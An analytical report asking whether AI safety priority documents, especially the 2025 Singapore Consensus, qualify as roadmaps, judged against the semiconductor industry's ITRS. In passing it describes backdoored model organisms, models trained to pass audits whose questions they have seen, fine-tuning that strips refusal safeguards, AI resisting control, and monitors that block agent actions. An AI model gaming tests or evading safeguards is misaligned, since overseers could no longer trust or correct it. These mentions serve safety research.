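# AI safety research-priority documents and whether they work as roadmaps

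## What the priority documents are and what would make one a roadmap

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of them. Technical research in the field covers how to test these systems, how to build them so that they behave as intended, and how to monitor and stop them once they are in use. *The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this technical work by its aim of making AI more trustworthy, not merely more powerful. It leaves out research on AI policy and concentrates on general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can take on a wide range of tasks.

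One of their examples is the "uplift study", in which researchers set people a task, such as carrying out a cyberattack, and compare those who have an AI system's help with those who don't. The difference shows how much the system would help a real attacker. Another is the "model organism", a simplified AI model that researchers build with a known defect, such as a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour, to check whether their safety methods can find it. The name comes from the mice that medical researchers give a disease to test a treatment.

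There are far more possible AI safety projects than the field can pursue at once. Since 2015, groups of researchers, institutes and companies have therefore published lists of the work they think matters most. These lists, called "priority documents" in this report, come in three kinds.

### Three kinds of priority document

A consensus document is one that many contributors from different institutions revise until it contains what they broadly agree on. The best-known is the Singapore Consensus of 2025. A committee of eight wrote a consultation draft and sent it to everyone attending a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries. Several rounds of comments and changes followed. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and officials from government AI safety institutes,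 all in a personal capacity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) is a second edition that came out of a similar meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. This process probably favours statements that every contributor is willing to sign, which makes it less likely to produce deadlines for particular laboratories.

An open-problem survey is a scholarly paper, usually with many authors, that reviews a field and lists its unanswered questions. In 2024, Anwar and colleagues published *Foundational challenges in assuring alignment and safety of large language models*, a survey of open problems with the kind of AI model behind today's chatbots. A survey's authors need to agree only among themselves, so they can be more detailed and opinionated than a conference can.

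A research agenda comes from a single institute, company or funder and sets out the research it will do, fund or recommend. One example is *Recommended directions*, published in 2025 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. An organisation with its own staff and budget can promise results by a date, which a group of a hundred conference attendees cannot, but it can also simply suggest work for other people, which is a much weaker commitment.

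The three kinds of document are not independent of each other. The consensus document by Tegmark and colleagues lists the Anwar survey and the Anthropic agenda among the thirteen earlier frameworks it names as sources, alongside the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by 33 governments. If the same topic appears in a survey, an agenda and a consensus document, that is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because the consensus document drew on the other two.

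### A synthesis that others called a roadmap

Tegmark and colleagues describe their text as a "comprehensive synthesis of research proposals" that aims to "identify and synthesise research priorities". The trade press called it a roadmap. MLex, a news service that covers regulation, used the term in both the headline and the summary of *Global AI experts chart roadmap for AI safety in Singapore-led consensus* (2025), published on 8 May 2025. Twelve days later, the AI auditing firm BABL AI published a news item by Werner (2025), *Singapore Consensus Outlines Global Roadmap for AI Safety Research*, which called the text a "landmark international roadmap".

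People close to the document, and not only headline writers, called it a roadmap. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, supplied two of the five writing coordinators. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, a post on the AI website of the OECD (an intergovernmental economic organisation), representatives of the agency offered governments "a globally aligned research roadmap" and said the Consensus was "not merely a list of ideas". For the second edition, Casper and Mindermann wrote of a "shared, prioritised research agenda", a term that falls between a list and a roadmap.

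A minister who hears a document called a roadmap for AI safety may reasonably assume that someone has worked out what has to be ready by when, and that someone is checking progress. If the document is only a well-made list, someone still has to do that planning.

### What a technology roadmap is

The term has a history in engineering management. Phaal (2020), in *Roadmapping for strategy and innovation*, traces the technique to the electronics company Motorola in the 1970s. Motorola's first published roadmap was for car radios and covered the next ten years. The semiconductor industry produced the first roadmap for a whole sector in 1992. Phaal cites a survey that found more than 2,000 public examples. He thinks some of these don't deserve the name, and he attributes the "proliferation" of so-called roadmaps with no link to the original method partly to the fame of the diplomatic "roadmap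 for peace" in the Middle East.

Even specialists disagree on what a roadmap is, and some of their definitions are very loose. Phaal quotes Bob Galvin, who ran Motorola while the technique was taking shape and called a roadmap "an extended look at the future of a chosen field of inquiry", put together from what its leading people know and imagine. Almost any priority document could meet that definition. Kerr and Phaal, in *Roadmapping and Roadmaps* (2022), proposed a tighter one as the standard, "a structured visual chronology of strategic intent". "Chronology" is the important word here. Phaal, Chaskel and colleagues explain in *Roadmapping Roadmapping* (2024) that many other planning tools lack an explicit time dimension.

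The International Energy Agency (IEA), which has produced some twenty roadmaps for energy technologies, gives practical advice that is much more demanding than its formal definition of a roadmap. *Energy Technology Roadmaps* (2014) defines one as "a dynamic set" of technical, legal, financial and other requirements that the participants identify, with no mention of a date. A page later, the agency recommends setting goals, preferably with numbers, such as a 25% improvement in the energy efficiency of commercial buildings in ten years. It also recommends interim milestones "pegged to specific dates", a list of gaps and barriers, actions to overcome them, and priorities with timelines.

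The strictest account, and the most useful one here, comes from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Garcia and Bray (1997), in *Fundamentals of Technology Roadmapping*, define a roadmap as a document that identifies the critical requirements for a product, the performance targets, and the alternative technologies and milestones for reaching those targets. They show the method on an energy-efficient car:

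1. The planners agree on the need, and turn it into requirements with targets: 60 miles per gallon by 2000 and 80 by 2005.
2. They pick the technical areas that could help, among them materials and engine controls.
3. They translate the target into terms that each area can use. To reach 80 miles per gallon, the engine controls may have to handle a certain number of variables and adjust the engine every so many milliseconds, which in turn requires a processor of a certain speed.
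4. They list the technologies that might do this, estimate when each will mature, and fix the points at which to declare a winner or drop a candidate.
5. They recommend which ones to pursue, and write a report that also covers the current state of each area and the "show-stoppers" that would sink the plan.

By the third step, a goal about fuel has become a specification that a chip engineer can meet or miss. Garcia and Bray took their real-life example from the American semiconductor roadmap, the forerunner of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). They say they wrote partly because people were confused by the different meanings of "roadmapping".

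### The five tests

Under Galvin's definition, whether AI safety has a roadmap is a trivial question, so the tests below follow the stricter working practice of Sandia and the IEA. A document can pass a test for only some of its items.

1. *Target.* Have the authors fixed a result that someone can check, and tied it to a date or to a level of AI capability? A roofer who promises a dry attic by 1 October has set a target, and one who promises progress on roofing has not. The roadmapping guides ask for dates. Capability levels are a concession to the subject, because people who cannot predict when AI will acquire some ability can still decide what must be ready before it does, just as engineers strengthen a bridge before they let heavier lorries across.

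2. *Status.* For each item, do the authors judge whether a solution exists, is known but unfinished, or is unknown? A pharmacist does this when she marks every drug on a list as in stock, on order or unobtainable. Garcia and Bray want the current status of every technology area in the report, and the IEA wants a baseline before the planning even starts. The remark that a problem needs more research does not count, since it is true of nearly everything on such lists.

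3. *Owner.* Does a named body answer for the item? When a family has a house rewired, the electrician has to make the wiring safe and the inspector has to find out whether it is.

4. *Order.* Do the authors rank the items, or explain which must come before which? Plasterers wait for the electrician, because otherwise somebody has to open the walls again. Garcia and Bray put the point in terms of the critical path, the chain of steps that decides when the whole project finishes: to speed up a technology that is not on it may gain nothing. The word "priorities" in a title does not settle the matter, because a list of forty priorities with no ranking leaves a funder with forty choices.

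5. *Review.* Does a later report go back to the earlier items and record what became of each? A dentist who opens last year's chart and ticks off the teeth she has since filled is reviewing, whereas one who starts a clean chart every year is not, however carefully she fills it in. The IEA blames many failures on this point: planners do not reconsider their priorities regularly, and a 20-year plan becomes irrelevant after only a few years.

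The third test needs splitting because "owner" covers two jobs. One body may have the duty to assess an item by following the work and reporting on its progress, while another may have the duty to deliver it, with the staff and money that requires. In its checklist for planners, the IEA asks separately who will make sure the goals are met and who will carry out the activities. The split matters for AI safety. The contributors to the Singapore Consensus spoke for themselves and not for their employers, so they could not commit OpenAI or Tsinghua University to deliver anything. But they could have asked five volunteers to track one topic and report back in a year. The lack of an assessor is therefore harder to excuse than the lack of a body to deliver the work, which may simply reflect who took part.

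The fifth test is easy to misapply because a new edition can be mistaken for a review. The Singapore Conference on AI's web page, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, describes the Consensus as a "living document" that continues to welcome views. That is a promise to keep the text current, but the authors could keep it by deleting stale items and adding new ones, without telling readers which old problems had been solved and which had merely gone out of fashion.

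The five tests leave out some of what roadmapping specialists want. Kerr and Phaal require a picture, but a table with dates would serve the same purpose. Garcia, in *Introduction to technology roadmapping*, expects an industry to settle on a common path for its research. That seems too much to ask of a field where researchers do not yet know which methods will work, and Garcia and Bray allow planners to follow several paths at once when uncertainty is high.

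A document that fails all five tests may still be a good one, because a list can serve other purposes. It would be unfair to grade it by a standard its writers never claimed to meet. The Singapore organisers wanted to demonstrate "substantial consensus" on which research areas matter, and to give scientists and policymakers a common starting point for discussion. Staff of rival companies and rival states put their names to the same text, which is worth knowing even if the text contains no dates. A doctoral student looking for a thesis topic needs a clear description of open problems much more than milestones. Funders can use a list to notice an area they have neglected.

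The roadmapping literature gives some support to this more generous view. Garcia and Bray put consensus about needs first among the uses of roadmapping, and Phaal reports the common claim that drawing up a roadmap does more good than the roadmap itself, because it gets people from different departments or companies to talk to each other. He also cautions that a healthy process should challenge the consensus, which applies particularly to consensus documents. Motorola required its planners to attach a minority report to every roadmap they agreed on.

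## How the semiconductor roadmap worked and what it achieved

For more than twenty years, rival makers of computer chips planned the next steps in their technology together. The US Semiconductor Industry Association began this in 1992 with a national roadmap, which Garcia and Bray took as their real-life example. The corresponding associations in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998, and a year later the five associations published the first international edition, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). The 2015 edition was the last.

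### How the industry wrote its roadmap

In *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, Flamm (2009) traces the project to American fears of falling behind Japan. In 1987 a Pentagon advisory board reported that US chipmakers were rapidly losing ground. The government responded by paying half of the $200 million annual budget of SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip companies.

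*International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) gives a first-hand account of the first roadmap, as both writers worked at SEMATECH and Spencer ran it. In November 1992, about 200 people from industry, universities and government met in Texas for three days. Eleven working groups had already revised a draft. At the workshop they alternated between separate and joint sessions because their plans depended on each other. For example, the people responsible for lithography, which prints the circuit pattern onto the silicon, had to know the plans for the wiring. On the last day, the groups took their remaining disagreements to an open debate.

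The international version made this a permanent routine. ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2007) describes the process. A committee with two to four members from each of the five regions coordinated the work, and sixteen working groups each wrote a chapter. Eleven groups covered the stages of making a chip, from design to packaging, and the other five covered matters that arise at many stages, such as measurement and environmental safety. Members came from chipmakers, their suppliers, government laboratories and universities, in proportions that varied with the subject. For example, the group on experimental devices had more researchers, and the lithography group had more equipment makers.

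The committee published a complete edition every odd year and updated the tables every even year. Each edition covered the next 15 years, so the 2007 edition ran to 2022.

### Reading one row of the tables

The core of each edition was a set of tables with years across the top and technical measurements down the side. One row gives the "half-pitch" of DRAM, the chips that serve as a computer's working memory. The half-pitch is half the distance from one metal line on the chip to the next. In the 2007 edition, the row falls from 65 nanometres (billionths of a metre) in 2007 to 45 in 2010, 32 in 2013 and 22 in 2016, with a figure for every year in between, and ends at 11 in 2022.

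In these figures, the half-pitch shrinks to about 0.7 of its previous length every three years. A memory cell shrinks by this factor in both length and width, so its area falls to 0.7 × 0.7, or about half, and twice as many cells fit on the same piece of silicon. The planners based this pace on Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles roughly every two years, rather than on what their engineers thought easy. They then asked what the industry would have to develop to keep the doubling going.

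The year at the top of the column is also defined exactly, as the year in which a first company has the technology in production, with its customers' approval to ship the product, and a second company follows, typically within three months. Anyone who knows the industry can check whether that has happened.

A supplier who saw "32 nanometres in 2013" could work backwards from that date. The editors reckoned that suppliers have to deliver prototype machines and materials two to three years before production, which here meant 2010 or 2011. The working groups set out what the target required of each part of the process. According to the lithography group, the standard printing method could reach 32 nanometres only by splitting each dense pattern into two coarser ones, which would almost double the cost of that step. The alternatives, including extreme ultraviolet light, were still in development.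 For memory chips with features smaller than 50 nanometres, the planners wanted an insulating material with a dielectric constant above 60 by 2009. Garcia and Bray's planners likewise set technical targets for their energy-efficient car.

The committee also used colours to show how much confidence a number deserved. White meant that a manufacturable solution existed and companies were already optimising it. Yellow meant that engineers had identified a solution and expected to finish it in time. Another symbol marked interim solutions, which were workarounds that would let production start on schedule. Red meant that nobody knew of a manufacturable solution, and people in the industry called the red part of the tables the "Red Brick Wall".

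Red numbers were warnings, and the editors asked readers not to treat them as targets. They said some people made the serious mistake of assuming that every number in the roadmap, whatever its colour, was "on the road to sure implementation". They also admitted that red covered two different situations. In some cases the experts expected the industry to reach the value eventually, perhaps late. In others they thought it never would, because progress would stop or another technique would make the number irrelevant.

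### How it does on the five tests

The ITRS passes the target test wherever its numbers are not red. It passes the status test easily because that test's three answers are nearly the same as the roadmap's three colours.

The roadmap did enough to pass on ordering the work, mainly by attaching dates to it. If the table called for a new insulating material in 2008 and a new memory structure in 2010, a laboratory knew which to tackle first. The committee also picked a limited number of "grand challenges" from the working groups' longer lists and divided them into near-term and long-term ones, but it did not rank the chapters against each other. The planners of 1992 had gone a little further by giving each production step a share of the total processing cost, with 35% for lithography and 25% for wiring and etching. A lithography group that wanted a more expensive machine could therefore see how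 much room it had in the budget.

A working group owned the assessment in each ITRS chapter and revisited it in the next edition, but no company had to deliver anything. The editors wrote that taking part did not "imply in any way a commitment" to comply with the targets, and that nobody should use them as a basis for legal claims. The title page carries a notice that the roadmap is for "technology assessment only".

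Companies still took the targets seriously. The 2007 editors accepted that the roadmap had been to some extent a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies used it to measure themselves against each other. A manager who expects her competitors to reach 45 nanometres in 2010 has a good reason to do the same, even if no contract requires it.

The roadmap also passes the review test. Surveys in 2003, 2005 and 2007 established when manufacturers had actually begun producing each generation of DRAM, and the editors plotted those dates on the same chart as the targets. They occasionally said outright that an earlier edition had been wrong. ITRS's *More Moore* (2015), a chapter of the final edition, notes that three-dimensional flash memory had come to market with larger cells and more layers than the 2011 projection had assumed, and that as a result manufacturers would soon need more than 100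 layers.

### Whether it made the industry faster

The best evidence that the semiconductor roadmap had an effect comes from the economist Flamm, who studied the speed-up in chipmaking during the 1990s. When Spencer took over SEMATECH in 1992, he set a goal of cutting the time between generations of chip technology from three years to two. The roadmap was central to this plan. Chipmakers and their suppliers used it to work out which technologies the next generation needed and when each had to be ready, and to direct extra research to the likely "showstoppers".

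The 1994 edition still assumed three years between generations. According to Flamm, the 250-nanometre generation arrived a year earlier than predicted, and the 1997 edition used a two-year interval for the generations that followed.

Flamm's claim about 250 nanometres is hard to reconcile with other records. The 1992 and 1994 tables, which Spencer and Seidel reproduce, both put this generation in 1998. The 2007 ITRS also gives 1998 as the year DRAM production at that size actually began, which would make it exactly on time. Flamm may have been referring to another product or using another definition.

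The speed-up itself is real. The table below compares two plans reported by Spencer and Seidel with the dates in the industry's surveys. The first plan, MicroTech 2000, came from a 1991 workshop held by the US government and a national advisory committee. The survey dates for the two middle rows follow from the editors' statement that DRAM kept to a two-year cycle from 1998 to 2004. The plans and the surveys measured slightly different things, so the comparison is approximate.

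| Generation | MicroTech 2000 plan (1991) | National roadmap (1994) | First DRAM production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 nm | 1996 | 1998 | 1998 |
| 180 nm | 1998 | 2001 | 2000 |
| 120–130 nm | 2000 | 2004 | 2002 |
| 90–100 nm | none | 2007 | 2004 |

The 1991 plan was about two years too fast. Spencer and Seidel recall that people in the industry thought such a pace was technically possible but doubted it would be profitable. The 1994 roadmap was too slow. Companies beat its dates by a growing margin, which reached three years at the end, and this doesn't fit the idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy very well. If the roadmap helped, it probably did so more by getting suppliers to work on the same problems at the same time than by setting the pace.

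Flamm's second piece of evidence is prices. He compares how fast they changed before and after 1995, adjusting for the quality of the product:

| Product | Yearly price change, 1991–95 | Yearly price change, 1995–99 |
|---|---|---|
| Microprocessors | −40% | −62% |
| DRAM | −8% | −53% |
| Power transistors | −1% | −10% |
| Diodes and similar single components | +4% | −9% |

Prices fell faster after 1995 in every category Flamm lists, which he takes as a sign that better manufacturing benefited the whole industry. This breadth can also count against him, because diodes are single components that gain little from finer lines, yet the annual rate of change in their prices dropped by 13 percentage points. Something besides new generations of technology must have been pushing prices down. Market conditions may be part of the reason. Spencer and Seidel report that the industry grew by more than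 25% a year in 1993 and 1994, and such strong demand tends to keep prices up, which would exaggerate the contrast between price trends before 1995 and afterward.

If each generation halves the area of a transistor and the cost of processing a square centimetre of silicon stays constant, three-year generations reduce the cost of a transistor by 1 − (1/2)^(1/3), or about 21% a year. Two-year generations reduce it by 1 − (1/2)^(1/2), or about 29% a year. (The 1992 planners expected the processing cost to fall only from $4.00 to $3.50 in 15 years.) The faster cycle by itself is therefore a substantial gain, but the price of microprocessors was falling by 62% a year.

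Flamm reaches a similar conclusion with a fuller model. He attributes about half of the fall in microprocessor prices to cheaper manufacturing and the rest to other sources, including better design. He credits between a sixth and a third of the manufacturing half, or 8% to 17% of the total fall, to the move from three-year to two-year generations. He calls this contribution "significant but not predominant", and thinks the calculation understates it somewhat because smaller transistors are also faster. But the estimate covers the whole effect of the faster cycle, whatever caused it. The roadmap's share must be smaller unless the roadmap was the only cause of the faster cycle, and nobody has measured that share.

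### The rival explanation

The main rival explanation is competition. Flamm acknowledges that competition was growing worldwide in these years, and that introducing new technology sooner was a logical response. Competition may also have reduced profit margins on microprocessors, in which case part of the price fall had nothing to do with technology. He cites a paper by three other economists arguing that margins may have played a significant role.

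Later events support this explanation. Later editions of the roadmap repeatedly forecast a return to three-year intervals, and some people in the industry called for one because the two-year pace was so expensive. When Flamm wrote, companies had mostly not heeded those calls. He explains that a company that slows down gains nothing if its competitors do the same, and may lose heavily if they don't. Competitive pressure therefore kept companies on a faster pace than the roadmap forecast.

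Still, a lens maker cannot learn from competition alone when another firm's light-sensitive coating will be ready. A new generation of chips requires many improvements from separate suppliers at once, and if one is late, the others have to wait. It seems likely that competition gave companies the motive to speed up and that the roadmap made it easier for them to do so together. Chipmakers had used Moore's Law as a common timetable even before 1992, but it didn't specify which supplier had to solve which problem.

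Both main accounts come from people with a stake in the matter. Spencer ran the consortium. Flamm mentions in a footnote that, as a US official, he had played a significant role in devising the policy of opening it to foreign companies. Neither could compare the chip industry with a similar one that had no roadmap. The ITRS probably helped, though its effect on prices was probably modest compared with everything else affecting them.

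### What the roadmap depended on

The roadmap had an organisation with money behind it. Spencer and Seidel put the cost of producing it at about $1 million a year, a small amount next to SEMATECH's original budget of $200 million. SEMATECH adopted the roadmap as its strategic plan and organised its departments to match the chapters, and the US government used it to help decide which semiconductor research to fund. No company had promised to deliver a particular item, but this backing partly made up for that because a well-funded body would pay someone to work on it.

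The companies also had some legal protection. Competitors who agree on when to introduce new technology can expect antitrust scrutiny, but a US law from the 1980s gave registered research consortia limited immunity from antitrust action. Flamm thinks the roadmap flourished under this law.

The semiconductor industry also had a shared measure of progress. For decades, shrinking the features on a chip improved almost everything customers cared about, including cost, speed and battery life. Chipmakers and suppliers who disagreed about methods could still agree that 45 nanometres was better than 65. A field that wants to copy the ITRS, such as AI safety, cannot assume it has any of these advantages.

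The chip industry eventually lost its single measure of progress. The planners had called each new generation a "technology node" and defined it by the smallest half-pitch on any product, usually DRAM. By 2007 flash memory, processors and DRAM were shrinking at different rates, and the editors dropped the term because a single indicator had become misleading. Manufacturers kept using it. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2013) gives the industry label for 2013 as "16/14", but lists the half-pitch of a logic chip that year as 40 nanometres.

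### What the planners got wrong

Because the tables kept many of the same rows, readers can check the old forecasts against later editions. The forecasts for the gate length of processors were inaccurate. The gate is the part of a transistor that switches the current on and off, and a shorter one generally allows faster switching. The figures below come from the 2007 edition, from ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2009) and from the 2013 edition.

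| Edition | Gate length for 2009 | Gate length for 2013 | Gate length for 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 20 nm | 13 nm | 10 nm |
| 2009 | 29 nm | 20 nm | 17 nm |
| 2013 | none | 20 nm | 17 nm |

The 2007 edition of the roadmap forecast gate lengths of 20 nanometres in 2009. The 2009 edition put the length at 29 nanometres, longer than the 25 the earlier edition had listed for 2007 itself, so the 2007 edition had evidently been too optimistic about the present as well as the future. Its nine-year forecast, a 9-nanometre gate in 2016, slipped by at least seven years, since the final edition placed gates below 10 nanometres in the period from 2023 to 2030.

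The 2009 correction held up well, since the 2013 planners arrived at the same values for 2013 and 2015. This is some evidence that regular review works, but it is limited because the values are the committee's own estimates, not independent measurements, and the 2013 editors noted that they were still calibrating the gate-length figures.

The DRAM forecast was slightly too cautious. The 2007 planners expected a half-pitch of 32 nanometres in 2013, but the 2013 edition lists 28. For later years, the planners expected the half-pitch to halve every eight years instead of every six. The 2007 planners also forecast 32 nanometres for logic chips in 2013. In 2009, the same year the committee corrected another row, it made this forecast less accurate by lowering it to 27. The actual figure reached 40 in 2010 and stayed there for three years.

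The plan for larger wafers shows how a target could slip when no one was committed to meeting it. Wafers are the silicon discs on which factories make chips, and a larger disc makes each chip cheaper. In the 2005 edition, the planners scheduled the move from 300 to 450 millimetres for 2012. In 2007 they widened the date to a range from 2012 to 2016, partly because no major equipment supplier had announced a prototype machine in time for 2012. They also warned that a factory for the new wafers might cost more than $4 billion, which many chipmakers could not afford, and that suppliers who doubted the size of the market might therefore delay their own investment. The planners had no way to get any company to move first, and by 2013 the date was 2018. The target had been seven years away in 2005 and was still five years away.

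### Why it ended and what replaced it

The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) succeeded the ITRS, and its organisers attribute the change to the roadmap's growing scope. Smartphones and tablets had changed the industry, and in December 2012 the ITRS committee decided to reorganise. Over the next two years it replaced the old structure with seven teams, covering subjects such as system integration and connections to the outside world, and renamed the project ITRS 2.0. By then the roadmap covered far more than the standard silicon transistor. In May 2016 it moved to the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, and became the IRDS, whose first edition is from 2017.

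This is the organisers' own account, and the 2013 edition of the ITRS suggests some less comfortable reasons. It says that in the 1990s a better manufacturing process led so directly to a better product that chipmakers gained considerable control over computer performance. The companies that designed phones and other complete systems had since taken that control back, and they cared about power consumption first. A roadmap of shrinking dimensions was a less useful guide to what those customers would buy. Shrinking was also slowing down and the different kinds of chip were becoming less alike, which made it harder to build sixteen or seventeen chapters around one set of numbers.

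The IRDS kept the 15-year horizon and the cycle of full editions and updates, with an update in 2023. Its organisers describe it as "a set of predictions". The ITRS editors had been reluctant to call their roadmap a prediction, and described it less as a forecast than as a way of showing where research was needed to keep Moore's Law going.

In 2023 the Semiconductor Research Corporation, an industry consortium that had helped organise the 1992 workshop, published a newer US roadmap, the Microelectronics and Advanced Packaging Technologies (MAPT) Roadmap.

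## What the 2025 Singapore Consensus sets down

The chip planners put years across the top of their tables, whereas the 2025 Singapore Consensus consists of about thirty pages of prose, and its longest table is a glossary. It could still be a roadmap, because deadlines can also be written in sentences. Finding out whether it sets any requires going through the items one at a time.

### How the committee wrote it

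Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority organised the one-day meeting on 26 April 2025. On the page about the conference, SCAI, the organisers wrote that participants had come to "set priorities" for safe AI. All eight members of the planning committee worked at universities or academic institutes: five in North America, two at Tsinghua University in Beijing and one in Singapore. Staff from the AI companies became involved only at the comment stage.

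The committee started from the topics in the International AI Safety Report and thirteen earlier frameworks, then asked a hundred people what was missing, which probably made the list longer. After the rounds of comment, Tegmark and colleagues published a version dated 8 May, twelve days after the meeting.

The agreement did not extend to vocabulary. The earlier frameworks used the same words in different senses, and the Singapore Consensus makes "no claims whatsoever" that its own definitions are better. It notes that researchers define "alignment" in several incompatible ways, and uses the word roughly to mean making AI behave as intended. It is hard to agree on a number before agreeing on what it measures, and the ITRS editors had defined even the year at the top of a column.

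### Three areas and 57 items

The Singapore Consensus divides the research into three areas. One of them, *risk assessment*, covers ways of finding out how likely and how severe a harm is. It includes the tests that outside auditors run on a company's model. The company worries that an auditor might steal the model, and the auditor worries that the company will train the model to pass if it sees the questions in advance. Ideally the tests would be "double-blind", so that the auditor cannot access the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the company cannot see which tests the auditor runs. Researchers know that secure arrangements are possible, but they still have to decide how much access each kind of test needs, and then somebody has to build the system.

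*Development* covers the work before release, which includes specifying how a system should behave, designing it, and verifying that it behaves that way. A typical problem is tampering with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A developer may train such a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, but someone who downloads it can train it further on harmful examples, and a few dozen steps are often enough to undo the safeguard. The Singapore Consensus suggests changing how developers originally train the model, or teaching it harmless falsehoods about dangerous subjects.

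*Control* covers monitoring and intervention once a system is in use. Bengio and others, for example, propose pairing an AI agent, which acts on its own, with a second system that has no goals and only makes estimates. When the agent proposes an action, the second system estimates the probability that the action would violate the safety rules under any plausible reading of them, and blocks the action if that probability is too high.

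The Singapore Consensus acknowledges that its research areas overlap. A filter that catches questions about bioweapons, for example, can count as part of a system's design or as a control on it, depending on where one draws the system's boundary.

The Singapore Consensus contains 57 items if each heading at the lowest level counts as one: 8 in risk assessment, 28 in development and 21 in control. This count includes the bold headings at the start of paragraphs and the short lists of research directions in two of the development sections. Another reader might get a slightly different total, for example because hardware that lets chip owners see or stop what is running on their machines appears under both monitoring and intervention. But the results below are so lopsided that splitting the items differently would hardly change them.

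### What a typical item contains

For most items, the Singapore Consensus explains a problem, cites some work on it, says what is difficult, and closes with a sentence on what researchers could do next. That closing sentence mentions "frontiers" in 19 of the 57 items, and in eight of those it uses the exact words "Frontiers for future work include".

The item on user monitoring is typical. AI companies want to identify customers who try to misuse a model. This is difficult because they can disguise their requests or spread them over several accounts, and because a crude filter will also catch researchers who attack the model to find its weaknesses. Frontier research aims to keep improving methods that identify risky behaviour "with a low false positive rate", which means without flagging many innocent users.

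A doctoral student could start work from this description. She learns what the problem is, why simple solutions fail, and where to find a paper on protecting well-meaning researchers. The description is much less useful to a manager who has to decide whether the problem is solved. On a service with ten million honest users, a false positive rate of 1% would flag 100,000 of them and a rate of 0.01% would flag 1,000, yet either rate might count as "low". The manager also cannot tell how many real attackers the method must catch, when it should be ready, or whether to fund it ahead of the next item.

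Some of the closing sentences contain even less. The item on training data lists several obstacles to keeping harmful material out, including the volume of text and the number of languages on the internet, and ends: "Frontiers for future work include addressing these challenges."

### Counting targets, owners and ranks

For each item, the count below records whether the Singapore Consensus gives a deadline, a checkable end point, a responsible body or a rank. A deadline could be a date or a level of AI capability. General terms such as "developers" do not count as a responsible body, since they could mean anyone in the industry.

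| Feature | Items out of 57 | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 0 | Methods for controlling AI that resists control, with no word on when they must be ready |
| End point that someone could check | 2 | Double-blind testing; interpretability tools that beat simpler ones |
| Named responsible body | 0 | General terms such as "AI service providers" |
| Rank | 0 | Remarks that a topic is central or neglected |

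Two end points in the Singapore Consensus are checkable, but only on a generous reading. One is double-blindness, which a testing arrangement either has or lacks, though the document presents it as an ideal. The other is in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, where the aim is to develop techniques that find and fix flaws better than "black-box" methods, which look only at a model's inputs and outputs. Researchers could compare the two approaches and determine which does better, but the document doesn't specify which flaws or models they should use.

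Several items lack a target for a good reason, since the research itself is supposed to produce the measure a target would need. The Singapore Consensus calls for a way to quantify how far a system is under meaningful human control. It also calls for "red lines" or risk thresholds, levels of capability or danger that should trigger a response. A target tied to capability has the form "before models can do X, have Y ready", and a risk threshold would supply the X. While the thresholds still need to be researched, it is difficult to write such targets for the rest of the list.

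This excuse doesn't cover every item. For tampering with open-weight models, the text already contains a unit and a baseline, since a few dozen training steps can defeat today's safeguards. The contributors could have proposed a target of safeguards that survive a hundred times as many steps. They would have argued about the number, and it might have turned out too easy or too hard. The chip planners had the same trouble with their targets and corrected them in later editions.

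The text does better on status. In at least a dozen items the writers judge how well existing methods work or what is holding them up, and some of these judgements are quite blunt:

- Secure testing arrangements are possible, and the remaining work is largely engineering.
- Hardware that can halt a forbidden computation faces mainly an engineering obstacle too.
- Current techniques cannot prevent people from copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, at least not on a large scale without a major loss of performance.
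- Mathematical proof cannot yet provide strong assurances about how the most advanced models will behave.
- Satisfying everyone who disagrees about how AI should behave is "fundamentally unsolvable", although voting and similar procedures can manage the disagreement.

An ITRS editor could have coloured the first two yellow and the next two red. The last resembles the other kind of red, which marks a value that the experts never expect to reach.

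The judgements are uneven, however. The Singapore Consensus describes tools for editing a model's knowledge as "limited", protection against tampering as "very limited", and the science of evaluating dangerous behaviour as "nascent", but these terms don't show which of the last two is further along. Other items have no stated status. For example, systems without any autonomy of their own, which might be among the more important ideas in the text, get only a one-line definition. A reader who wanted to list the status of every item would have to judge it themselves and leave many entries blank.

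The Singapore Consensus names no one to carry out the work on any item or to track its progress. It mentions, as an example of promising work, that an MIT group including Tegmark has outlined a programme for measuring how reliably weaker AI systems can oversee stronger ones, but it does not ask the group to report back.

The Singapore Consensus lists its development items in the order in which engineers build a system, from specification to verification. This order describes the steps of a single project, so a funder can't use it to decide whether to pay for better specifications or better verification this year. The writers occasionally mention a dependency: safety training relies on a valid specification, and a better understanding of a model's internals could help confirm that it has really unlearned something dangerous. Someone could use these remarks to draw the beginnings of a critical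 path, but the contributors did not.

### Areas of mutual interest

The only label that sorts the topics is "area of mutual interest", which marks research that competitors would benefit from sharing. The usual comparison is with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information. Tegmark made the same case to the broadcaster Euronews, saying that AI companies want to share their safety concerns and "don't have to share their secret sauce" (Davies, 2025, *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*).

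The writers attach the label four times:

1. Risk thresholds.
2. Some research on dangerous capabilities. A country that discovers that a new model could help criminals may want to warn its rivals, so that they can guard against it too.
3. Logs of serious incidents, and the systems for collecting them.
4. Assessments of how well companies' risk management works.

The idea comes from *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), which shares several contributors with the Consensus, including Bengio and the writing coordinator Sören Mindermann. The paper examines four fields of research and considers what could go wrong if rival states worked on each of them together. Joint work might speed up dangerous AI everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose national secrets, or let a partner do damage, for instance by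 hiding a back door in shared software.

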